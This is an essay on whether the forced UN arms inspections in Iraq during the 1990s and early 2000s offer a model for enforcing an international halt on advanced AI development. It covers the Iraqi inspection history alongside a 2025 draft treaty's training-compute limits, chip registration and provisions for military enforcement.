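# Coercive Inspections Backed by Force as a Model for Policing an AI Moratorium

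## What coercive inspection is and why it is proposed for a halt to AI

Coercive inspection is arms inspection that a state accepts because other states threaten it with force or other severe harm if it refuses. Iraq is the main case. In early 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The United Nations then made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its longer-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, and admitting inspectors to verify this. Inspectors worked in the country until December 1998, returned in November 2002 and left in March 2003, a day before the United States invaded. Some advocates of an AI moratorium, an internationally enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, have cited this episode as a precedent.

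The phrase "coercive inspections" came into common use only after the inspections of the 1990s. In *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the endowment's president, Jessica Mathews, proposed "comply or else" inspections, under which Saddam Hussein's government would be overthrown if it didn't comply. A follow-up report by Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues called the idea a "comply-or-else, non-negotiated regime of coercive inspections". Mathews wanted tougher inspections than those of the 1990s, which she thought had favored Iraq. In its broader sense, the phrase also covers those earlier inspections, because Iraq tolerated them under threat.

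Most arms inspection relies instead on the consent of the country being inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has to admit the inspectors because it agreed to do so when it joined. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to inspect each other under the INF treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear forces. Each side accepted inspectors because it wanted to send its own. A government that no longer wants such an agreement can leave, as the United States left the INF treaty in 2019. According to *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), most such arrangements assume that members comply. The inspectors in Iraq had to work against an adversary.

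The distinction between consensual and coercive inspection is not entirely sharp, because Iraq also consented on paper. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq notifying the UN that it accepted the terms, which it did three days later. But nobody had negotiated those terms with Iraq. They were a condition for ending hostilities, as an overview in The Conversation notes. The Iraqi case differs in the consequences of refusing. A country that stays out of the chemical weapons treaty forgoes a bargain, while Iraq in April 1991 faced the army that had just beaten it and an embargo that would last until it disarmed.

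Coercive inspection also differs from bombing a suspect site. A strike can destroy only what the attacker already knows about, while inspectors can look for the rest and stay to watch what the government does next. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq research reactor in an airstrike in June 1981. According to *Iraq*, a chronology from the US-based Arms Control Association, the attack reportedly led Iraq to step up its effort to get nuclear weapons.

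Even so, inspectors depend on the cooperation of the state they inspect. The threat of force is meant to secure that cooperation and cannot replace it. Richard Butler, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq in their last phase before the 1998 bombing, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that all such missions share the weakness of relying on the state's cooperation, and that Iraq never fully cooperated.

### Who inspected Iraq, and when

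The Security Council is the UN body that can bind member states and authorize force. It has fifteen members, and the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. For Iraq, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed, handled nuclear weapons and formed an Action Team to do so. The two worked closely together, and UNSCOM designated undeclared sites for both. Rolf Ekéus, a Swede, ran UNSCOM until mid-1997, when Butler, an Australian, took over.

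In December 1999, a year after the inspectors had left, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Three of the five permanent members abstained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ* describes the new commission as weaker at first than the old one, and it could not enter the country until late 2002, when the Council gave it stronger powers. UNMOVIC and the IAEA then carried out more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites in under four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

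The dates below from April 1991 to July 1998 come largely from the United Nations' chronology of UNSCOM. The others come from the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 Feb 1991 | A ceasefire halts the fighting between Iraq and the US-led coalition. |
| 3 Apr 1991 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 687, which sets the disarmament terms. Iraq accepts on 6 April. |
| 18 Apr 1991 | Iraq hands in its first declaration (its own account of what it has) and denies having a biological weapons program. |
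| 9 Jun 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection. |
| 23–28 Jun 1991 | Iraqi personnel fire warning shots as inspectors try to stop vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. |
| 21–30 Sep 1991 | Iraq holds IAEA inspectors in a parking lot for four days over nuclear documents. It lets them go after the Council threatens enforcement. |
| 11 Oct 1991 | The Council approves plans for long-term monitoring. Iraq rejects them until 26 November 1993. |
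| 19 Mar 1992 | Iraq admits to 89 undeclared missiles and to undeclared chemical weapons, most of which it says it destroyed on its own. |
| 6–29 Jul 1992 | Iraq keeps inspectors out of its Ministry of Agriculture. |
| 19 Jan 1993 | France, the UK and the US bomb sites in southern Iraq. Iraq allows UNSCOM flights to resume. |
| 1 Jul 1995 | Iraq admits to an offensive biological weapons program. |
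| 8 Aug 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, leaves for Jordan. Iraq then hands over large amounts of hidden documents. |
| 19–22 Jun 1996 | After Iraq denies access to several sites, Ekéus agrees to special procedures for "sensitive" ones. |
| 13 Nov 1997 | Iraq expels UNSCOM's American staff. Most of the other inspectors withdraw, and all return on 21 November. |
| 23 Feb 1998 | UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq agree on procedures for eight "presidential sites". Inspectors complete their first visits on 4 April. |
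| 5 Aug 1998 | Iraq suspends cooperation with UNSCOM and IAEA inspections. |
| 16 Dec 1998 | The inspectors withdraw. Hours later the US and the UK start bombing (Operation Desert Fox). |
| 17 Dec 1999 | The Council creates UNMOVIC. |
| 8 Nov 2002 | Resolution 1441 gives Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. |
| 27 Nov 2002 | Inspections resume. |
| 18 Mar 2003 | The inspectors leave. |
| 19 Mar 2003 | The US-led invasion begins. |

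This record would appeal to someone looking for a way to police a ban. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the inspectors destroyed more of Iraq's unconventional weapons than the coalition did in the war. A UN panel concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". In a fact sheet, SIPRI found that Iraq backed down in each crisis once it saw that others were prepared to use force, but that every crisis made the outside powers less willing to go through another.

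### The case for a moratorium and the draft agreement

The argument for halting AI starts from how developers build it. An automated training process sets a modern system's hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built this way, substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could permanently disempower humanity and would plausibly drive it extinct. They want nobody to build one until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. A halt by one country would achieve little because its rivals would continue. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch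 up in six months. The halt would therefore have to be global, and someone would have to verify compliance. Many researchers are less alarmed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at all tasks at 10% or more, but most did not. Scher and colleagues reply that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of extinction. They concede that a halt would forgo useful technology, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

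In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form the first Executive Council, which could make new decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would receive each country's declarations, coordinate inspections and keep the technical limits up to date. The Технical Body's Director-General could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

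The draft agreement's central limits apply to training runs and are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The agreement bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to the Technical Body, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is deliberately low to allow for improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have exceeded the limit.

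A second set of limits covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The 16-chip limit fits the training limits. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so sixteen running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second. At that rate, a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week but takes two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models quickly, but a forbidden one only very slowly.

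That calculation holds only if algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If the trend continued, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the sixteen chips could produce it in a week. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to police than a building full of chips. To enforce this, it provides for interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organizations, and protection for whistleblowers.

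### Where force comes in

Most of the checking in the draft agreement is inspection by consent. Scher and colleagues model its short-notice visits to suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention and borrow other language from the American-Soviet missile treaties. Inspection between the United States and China almost has to rest on consent, since neither can expect to frighten the other into opening its data centers.

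Article XII of the draft agreement allows coercion, in the form of what it calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to try, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. These measures are a last resort, to be used after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council unless time is short, and the article forbids using them as a pretext for regime change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a companion version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets up different institutions, including a fifteen-seat council that decides most things by majority vote, but it keeps Protective Actions, and a country that withdraws remains exposed to them. Under these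 terms, unlike those of the INF treaty, a country without the means to deter the coalition could not protect itself by staying out or withdrawing, and its position would begin to resemble Iraq's.

How often the threat would be needed depends on what governments come to believe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, argues that a government that understood the danger would join out of fear for its own people's lives. It reserves force for exceptions, such as a leader who would accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power. But it is far from obvious that such leaders would be rare. The more governments would accept that gamble, the more a moratorium would have to rely on threats, and the more the Iraqi experience matters.

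In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite precedents for states acting this way. They list the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and "the international response to Iraq's nuclear noncompliance in the 1990s". They cover Iraq in three sentences, naming UNSCOM as the body that oversaw disarmament and writing that noncompliance with its inspections eventually led to Operation Desert Fox.

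These three sentences wrongly pair "nuclear" with UNSCOM, because the IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear file. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA got much further than UNSCOM did, and in February 1999 it reported no indication that Iraq still held meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material. The larger open questions concerned biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq stopped cooperating with both bodies in August 1998, so the dispute involved the IAEA too. But a reader who knew only these sentences would think Operation Desert Fox was a response to a nuclear weapons program, and little in the record supports that.

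The account also stops in December 1998. Iraq declared the inspections over during the bombing, and for almost four years it admitted no inspectors except IAEA staff on limited visits to declared nuclear sites. Inspectors returned briefly under UNMOVIC before the 2003 war. The example shows that governments have bombed a country over arms inspections, but judging whether the bombing helped the inspectors requires the later years, which Scher and colleagues leave out. The omission is also curious because their proposal rules out regime change, which is how the Iraqi case ended.

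As of December 2026, no agreement of this kind exists. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will was missing and suggested building up to a halt in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments are discussing milder measures. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, which would depend on consent.

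## Setting the terms: what is demanded and what is promised

Before inspectors can check anything, the states backing them have to say what the target must do and what it will get for doing it. For Iraq, the Security Council set out the demands in detail and kept adding to them. The main promise took up one paragraph, and the United States cast doubt on it within two months.

### What the Council demanded

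The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The resolution gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of everything it had to give up. This covered its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to declare its nuclear holdings, hand any weapon-usable material to the IAEA and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

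The Council set a short timetable, under which most of the work was to be finished by the summer of 1991. The Secretary-General had 45 days to submit a plan, and Iraq then had 45 days from the plan's approval to surrender its chemical and biological items and destroy its missiles under supervision. A plan for long-term monitoring was due within 120 days.

Resolution 687 did not specify what inspectors could do once they arrived. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that UN officials sent Iraq a set of rules for this on 6 May 1991. Iraq rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them eight days later after heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. The rules let inspectors enter any site, declared or not, without notice, and gave Iraq no right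 to refuse. Inspectors could also take documents and samples, interview staff, install cameras and fly over the country.

By August the Council had evidence that Iraq was hiding things. On 15 August it unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which found Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms. According to the text printed in *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991), a US government wire report, the resolution demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. It forbade Iraq to move or destroy relevant equipment without the inspectors' consent. Resolution 687 had banned only nuclear work related to weapons, but Iraq now had to halt all nuclear activity, except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry, until the Council found it in full compliance.

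In Resolution 715, adopted on 11 October 1991, the Security Council added long-term monitoring with no end date. The monitoring plans extended to civilian plants and laboratories that could make banned items. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991), the Iraqi ambassador calls the arrangement "a new type of occupation". He complained that UNSCOM could rewrite the plan's technical annexes without the Council's prior approval, and that Iraq would have to answer any question the inspectors asked. He compared Resolution 687 to a mythical tree that kept sprouting unrelated branches, and the British ambassador, David Hannay, replied that branches usually belong to their trees.

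Hannay was right about the text, since Resolution 687 had called for a monitoring plan. But the Iraqi ambassador also had a point, because Iraq had accepted its obligations in April before anyone had written down how far they went.

### The promise in paragraph 22

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an embargo stopped other countries from buying Iraqi oil. In paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the Security Council promised that the ban on Iraqi exports would "have no further force or effect" once it agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament actions in paragraphs 8 to 13. The Council also had to approve a program for paying war damages, but that was its own task rather than Iraq's.

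The promised relief required the Council's agreement, so a single permanent member could withhold it indefinitely. Paragraph 21 covered the other half of the embargo, on sales to Iraq, and set a much vaguer test. Every sixty days the Council would review those restrictions in the light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including its record on all relevant resolutions. Disarmament alone could therefore earn Iraq the right to sell oil, but the right to buy freely also depended on its general conduct.

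On 20 May 1991, before UNSCOM had begun its first chemical weapons inspection, a reporter asked President George H. W. Bush whether sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein did. Bush replied that the United States would lift them only if Iraq complied with every provision of the resolutions. When the reporter pressed him, he added that "we don't want to lift these sanctions" while Saddam Hussein was in power. The exchange appears in the official transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1991). Two days later, Secretary of State James Baker took the same position before Congress. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991) reported in The Times of London, in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, that this position went beyond the terms of the ceasefire resolution. Britain agreed with Washington, according to *US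 and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) in the energy newsletter MEES.

Iraq still bargained for relief. In October 1991 its ambassador told the Council that his government regretted having accepted Resolution 687 without a guarantee that the embargo would end. For the next two years Iraq refused to accept Resolution 715. According to the UN Special Commission's *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993), Iraq wanted the oil embargo lifted before monitoring began. For a time it would not let UNSCOM install cameras at two rocket test stands, because it thought this would be monitoring under a resolution it had not accepted. According to the United Nations, Iraq indicated that it would accept the resolution if convinced that a process for lifting the embargo would begin, but Ekéus insisted on unconditional acceptance.

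The wording of Resolution 687 supported Ekéus, because Iraq had to comply with the monitoring provisions before it could sell oil. But he had little to offer Iraq, since the Council decided whether those sales could resume. In October 1993 Iraq offered new information about its suppliers and at first wanted UNSCOM to declare it adequate before seeing it. Iraq then asked for a statement that it had met its obligations, apart from future monitoring. Ekéus could promise only to check the new material quickly and eventually report to the Council. Iraq finally accepted Resolution 715 in November, after its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had held talks with Ekéus and members of the Council in New York.

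This bargaining suggests that Iraqi leaders still thought relief was possible in 1993, despite what Bush had said. But Iraq had not yet met the conditions of paragraph 22 on any reading, because it was still denying the offensive biological weapons program that it admitted to in July 1995. The United States never had to vote on a report that Iraq had complied, so nobody can say how it would have voted.

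American statements nonetheless became more categorical. In *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), the new Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view of other governments that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons of mass destruction. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with all the Council's resolutions, then added that overwhelming evidence showed that Saddam Hussein's intentions "will never be peaceful". Together, these statements left his government no way to end the embargo, though a successor government could expect a rapid dialogue.

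Iraq's Permanent Representative to the UN protested the next day in a *Letter dated 27 March 1997*, which quoted paragraph 22 and accused Washington of using the Council to settle accounts. The letter was right to cite paragraph 22, which governed Iraq's oil exports. Albright's test resembles the one in paragraph 21, which applied to goods going into Iraq.

A better-known remark by President Bill Clinton is weaker evidence. On 14 November 1997, the day after Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff, Clinton said that Saddam Hussein had just ensured that sanctions would stay "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". In the full transcript, *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), he goes on to rule out any easing for as long as Iraq was "out of compliance". At a press conference a month later, Clinton opposed lifting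 sanctions until Saddam "complies" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Iraq Sanctions*, an advocacy group's list of statements meant to show that compliance would not have ended the embargo, also quotes a US official, Martin Indyk, saying in September 1998 that the resolutions provided for lifting sanctions once Iraq had fully complied. An Iraqi reader could have found support both for the view that compliance would end the sanctions and for the view that it would not.

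The Iraq Liberation Act, which Clinton signed on 31 October 1998, made it much harder to believe that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he disarmed. The act declared that US policy should be to support efforts to remove his regime and authorized up to $97 million in military aid for opposition groups. It did not authorize an American invasion, but it had no provision for dropping the policy if Iraq disarmed.

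These statements cannot explain how Iraq's defiance began, because Iraq filed its first false declaration on 18 April 1991, a month before Bush's press conference. However, MEES described the American and British positions in May as reaffirmations, so Baghdad may have heard something similar earlier. The Iraq Liberation Act cannot explain why Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections in August 1998 either, because the Act became law almost three months later. American policy more plausibly affected Iraq's conduct between those dates, by giving it less reason to abandon a deception it had already begun.

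### Why a threat needs an assurance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to keep them from acting. He argued that either kind of threat needs a matching assurance. A gunman who threatens to shoot if his victim takes another step must also convince the victim that he won't shoot if they stand still.

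A simple inequality puts this in numbers. Suppose that a government thinks it faces a chance p of attack if it refuses to comply, and a chance p0 of attack even if it complies. An attack would do it harm H. Complying costs it C, which includes the lost weapons and whatever danger comes from disclosing them, and brings a chance q of relief worth R. Refusing then has an expected cost of pH. Complying has an expected cost of C + p0H − qR. The government does better by complying if

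(p − p0)H + qR > C.

The threat affects a government's decision only through the difference between p and p0. If the government expects the same chance of attack either way, the first term is zero, however severe the attack would be.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. C is 30 and p is 0.6 throughout, so the government always sees the same chance of attack if it refuses.

| Situation | H | R | p0 | q | (p − p0)H + qR | Result |
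|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance brings safety and perhaps relief | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | Complies |
| Compliance brings little safety and no relief | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| The same, with a threat twice as severe | 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | Refuses |
| Compliance brings safety but no relief | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | Complies |
| Mild threat, valuable relief | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | Complies |
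| Mild threat, relief withdrawn | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |

Safety matters more than relief when the threat is severe, as in the first four rows, but relief is decisive in the last two. Those two rows are probably closer to Iraq's position for most of the 1990s, when the likely punishment was a few days of bombing and the embargo was cutting off most of its oil income. Statements that sanctions would stay regardless lowered q, which weakened the larger of the two incentives. By 2002 the threat was invasion, so p0 mattered most. Mathews's plan of that year therefore required the United States to promise not to attack while inspections were working.

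The inequality leaves out partial compliance, which Iraq used constantly. A government that surrenders only what inspectors have already found may avoid an attack while giving up much less than full compliance would require. At the October 1991 meeting the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said that Iraq had complied with the general tenor of each resolution "reluctantly, grudgingly and half-heartedly", and hoped that it would do so again. A threat that gets grudging compliance may still be too weak to get an honest declaration.

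### The terms of an AI moratorium

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would negotiate as equals, and each would accept limits in exchange for the other's. Each would therefore be rewarded as it complied, whereas Iraq had to disarm first and then wait for a vote.

States that negotiate as equals get weaker inspections. Tucker argued that the rules in Iraq were far more intrusive than any negotiated system could be, because the winners of a war imposed them on the loser. Scher and colleagues nevertheless want extensive access for inspectors, including continuous physical access to AI chips, at least at first. They admit that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. Washington and Beijing might well negotiate looser inspections.

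Other countries would be in a less equal position. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join, given the influence of the two leading powers, and suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these benefits were not enough, economic sanctions could follow. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Although it would not have lost a war, a small country that joined under those conditions would not have written the terms and would start without a seat on the Executive Council.

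The terms would probably also tighten over time, because the coalition would have to lower its computing limits as algorithms improved. Members in good standing would then make the Iraqi ambassador's complaint about the tree. An agreement can reduce this problem by specifying in advance who may change the limits and on what evidence. The draft's thirty-day restriction on emergency changes does some of this.

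Access to computing power would be a more flexible reward than ending an embargo. A coalition could grant some access when a country declared its chips, grant more when it admitted inspectors, and cut it back if the country stopped cooperating. From late 1996 an oil-for-food arrangement let Iraq sell some oil to pay for civilian needs, but this partial relief was not a reward for cooperation, and Albright stressed that it had nothing to do with lifting sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with chips could break the agreement and move quickly toward superintelligence. Remote access to chips in somebody else's data center would be a safer reward, though a less attractive one.

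The draft's ban on using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change is meant to keep p0 low. Resolution 687 gave Iraq a similar assurance on paper by affirming its sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence, and Iraq quoted those words against Albright in a letter of March 1997. But they did little to reassure the Iraqi government, because the most powerful member of the Council openly wanted it removed. The draft's ban would lose much of its value in the same way if an American or Chinese leader said that some hostile government could never be trusted with advanced chips.

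The coalition would also have to decide how sanctions on a holdout end. If lifting them required the consent of both Washington and Beijing, either could keep the other's ally under sanctions after it had complied, just as one veto could keep Iraq's oil off the market. Alternatively, sanctions could lapse after a year of clean inspections unless both governments voted to renew them. That would make the promise of relief easier to believe, but it would also let either power end sanctions on an ally whose cheating the inspectors had missed.

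Countries that comply will also want to know when the moratorium itself will end. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, but they suggest a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Even Paragraph 22 was more definite, because it referred to a finite list of things to destroy.

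## Gaining entry under threat

By May 1991 Iraq had accepted rules that let inspectors enter any site without notice, but it repeatedly blocked them over the next seven years. Each time, it took threats, bombing or bargaining to get them in.

### Threats and air strikes, 1991 to 1993

The first serious confrontation was over calutrons, giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium for a bomb. In late June 1991 an IAEA team glimpsed several on flatbed trucks bound for an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the team out of the barracks, and by the time they let it in, the trucks had gone. According to Tucker, American satellites then tracked the trucks to a military depot in Fallujah, and UNSCOM's headquarters in New York passed the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were driving out and chased them until Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

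The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA flew to Baghdad. Tim Trevan, who later became UNSCOM's political adviser, wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that they told Saddam Hussein to allow access or suffer "severe consequences", which was UN code for military action. By 5 July Iraq had promised immediate access and conceded the right to stop and search moving vehicles. The inspectors got the calutrons, but Iraq's continued obstruction led the Security Council to find it in "material breach" in August. Governments understood that phrase as permitting any member state to enforce the resolutions militarily (Saiontz 1997, *A Chronology of Diminishing Response*).

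In September 1991 an IAEA team found documents on nuclear weapon design in a building in Baghdad. Iraqi officials seized some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, soldiers held the team in the parking lot for four days. The Security Council demanded that Iraq let the inspectors leave with all the documents, the Council's president threatened enforcement, and Iraq complied. In the same week Iraq sent a letter that the Council took as unconditional acceptance of Resolution 707, which ended a dispute over whether UNSCOM could fly its own helicopters.

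On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad after a tip that it held an archive on ballistic missiles. Iraq refused. The next day the UN Security Council called this a "material and unacceptable breach", but its statement contained no threat. Tucker says the Council made the threat of military action that finally got inspectors into the building. The White House's *Timeline detailing history of efforts to obtain weapons inspections in Iraq* attributes the threat to members of the Council, which fits the statement's wording better. Tucker puts the standoff at 17 days, while the United Nations dates the refusal from 6 to 29 July. Either way, Iraq had time to empty the building, and the evidence inside suggested it had.

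Outside powers first used force over inspections in January 1993, after Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly into the country in its own aircraft. Iraq also sent aircraft and missile batteries into the southern no-fly zone, where the United States, Britain and France had banned Iraqi flights, and took weapons from the demilitarized strip along the Kuwaiti border. The Council twice warned of "serious consequences".

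According to *Iraqi Challenges and U.S. Responses* (Prados, 2002), about 110 allied aircraft attacked missile sites and control centers in southern Iraq on 13 January. Days later the United States fired 45 cruise missiles at a factory complex it linked to the nuclear program. One went off course and hit a Baghdad hotel, killing at least three civilians. On 19 January Iraq declared a ceasefire and allowed UNSCOM's flights to resume. The strikes probably helped, but the allies were responding to several provocations at once, so the episode is weak evidence about what it takes to gain access when access is the only dispute.

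### Sensitive sites and American inspectors, 1996 and 1997

Inspectors met relatively little interference from mid-1993 until 1996. UNSCOM then began to investigate what it called Iraq's "concealment mechanism", the organization that hid banned weapons. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the Special Republican Guard both ran this mechanism and protected the regime. Inspectors now wanted to enter the bases of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, and his government had reasons to keep them out even where it had no weapons to hide.

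On 8 March 1996 a team of 43 went to a Ministry of Irrigation building in central Baghdad to look for missile documents. Iraq kept the team outside for about 18 hours, until Ekéus and Tariq Aziz agreed to let part of it in. UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that any incriminating papers had probably not survived the wait. The inspectors found a burning incinerator, and Iraq's UN ambassador told reporters that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". On 11 March the same team waited 11 hours outside a Republican Guard barracks where the Americans suspected Iraq was hiding missile launchers. The Council called such delays clear violations, but it did not find a material breach or threaten Iraq.

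In June Iraq declared five Guard bases off limits, citing national security, and its troops aimed antiaircraft missiles at UNSCOM helicopters. Until then, Tucker writes, Iraq had delayed inspections but never rejected them outright. On 12 June the Council unanimously demanded unrestricted access, again without a threat, and the next day Iraq turned away another team. Ekéus went to Baghdad and reached an agreement with Aziz on 22 June. Iraq agreed to open all sites, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns by following special procedures at places Iraq called "sensitive".

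The United Nations' record of later incidents implies that Iraq was supposed to freeze all movement inside a sensitive site once inspectors had designated it. It did not always do so. On 13 September 1997, an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector who was in a helicopter trying to photograph vehicles moving inside one such site. Four days later, while seeking access to another site, inspectors filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

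On 29 October 1997 Aziz told the Council that Iraq would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff. He gave them a deadline to leave Iraq and asked UNSCOM to withdraw the U-2, an American spy plane that photographed sites for it. This contradicted the 1991 monitoring plan, which obliged Iraq to "accept unconditionally" anyone UNSCOM sent. The Council warned of serious consequences and imposed a travel ban on the officials responsible. Iraq expelled the Americans on 13 November, and Butler withdrew most of the other inspectors rather than carry on without them.

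Russia then negotiated their return. It promised Iraq to work for a speedy end to sanctions and for more "balanced" teams, though American officials denied having agreed to any conditions. The inspectors, including the Americans, went back on 21 November. UNSCOM had kept its right to choose its own staff, but a permanent member of the Council was now publicly committed to Iraq's main demand. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, recalls in *Canaries in the cooling tower* that Russia and France kept pressing for changes to the way UNSCOM worked. He thought Iraq was making good progress in dividing the Council.

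### The presidential sites

In the autumn of 1997 Iraq also began turning inspectors away from what it called presidential sites. In January 1998 it stopped an inspection led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer, complaining that his team had too many Americans and Britons and accusing him of being a spy. The team left after three days. Aziz then told Butler that eight presidential sites would stay closed. By early February American air strikes seemed imminent.

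UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan arrived in Baghdad on 20 February. The same day, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998), the Council more than doubled the amount of oil Iraq could sell to buy food and medicine. Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum three days later. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* judged that the memorandum "almost certainly averted military strikes".

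In the text attached to Annan's *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. But at the eight sites, inspectors would belong to a Special Group that included senior diplomats and was led by a commissioner appointed by Annan.

The detailed procedures in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* left most decisions to the inspectors. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decided whether and when to enter a site and chose the team leader. At least two diplomats had to accompany the team as observers. Iraq would receive notice of each visit, but UNSCOM or the IAEA decided how far in advance. If an Iraqi official objected to the search of a particular building, the team had to consider the objection but could then overrule it.

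Duelfer led the first visits, which ended on 4 April. He took seventy inspectors around more than a thousand buildings, accompanied by busloads of ambassadors. They found no paper, and the Iraqis had removed the computers. Duelfer writes that Iraq had two months to prepare, although the dates allow less than six weeks. Access improved for a while. In May Butler reported that Iraq had done enough for the travel ban to end, but in August Iraq suspended all cooperation with inspections.

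| Confrontation | Threat or action | Length | What inspectors got | What Iraq got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
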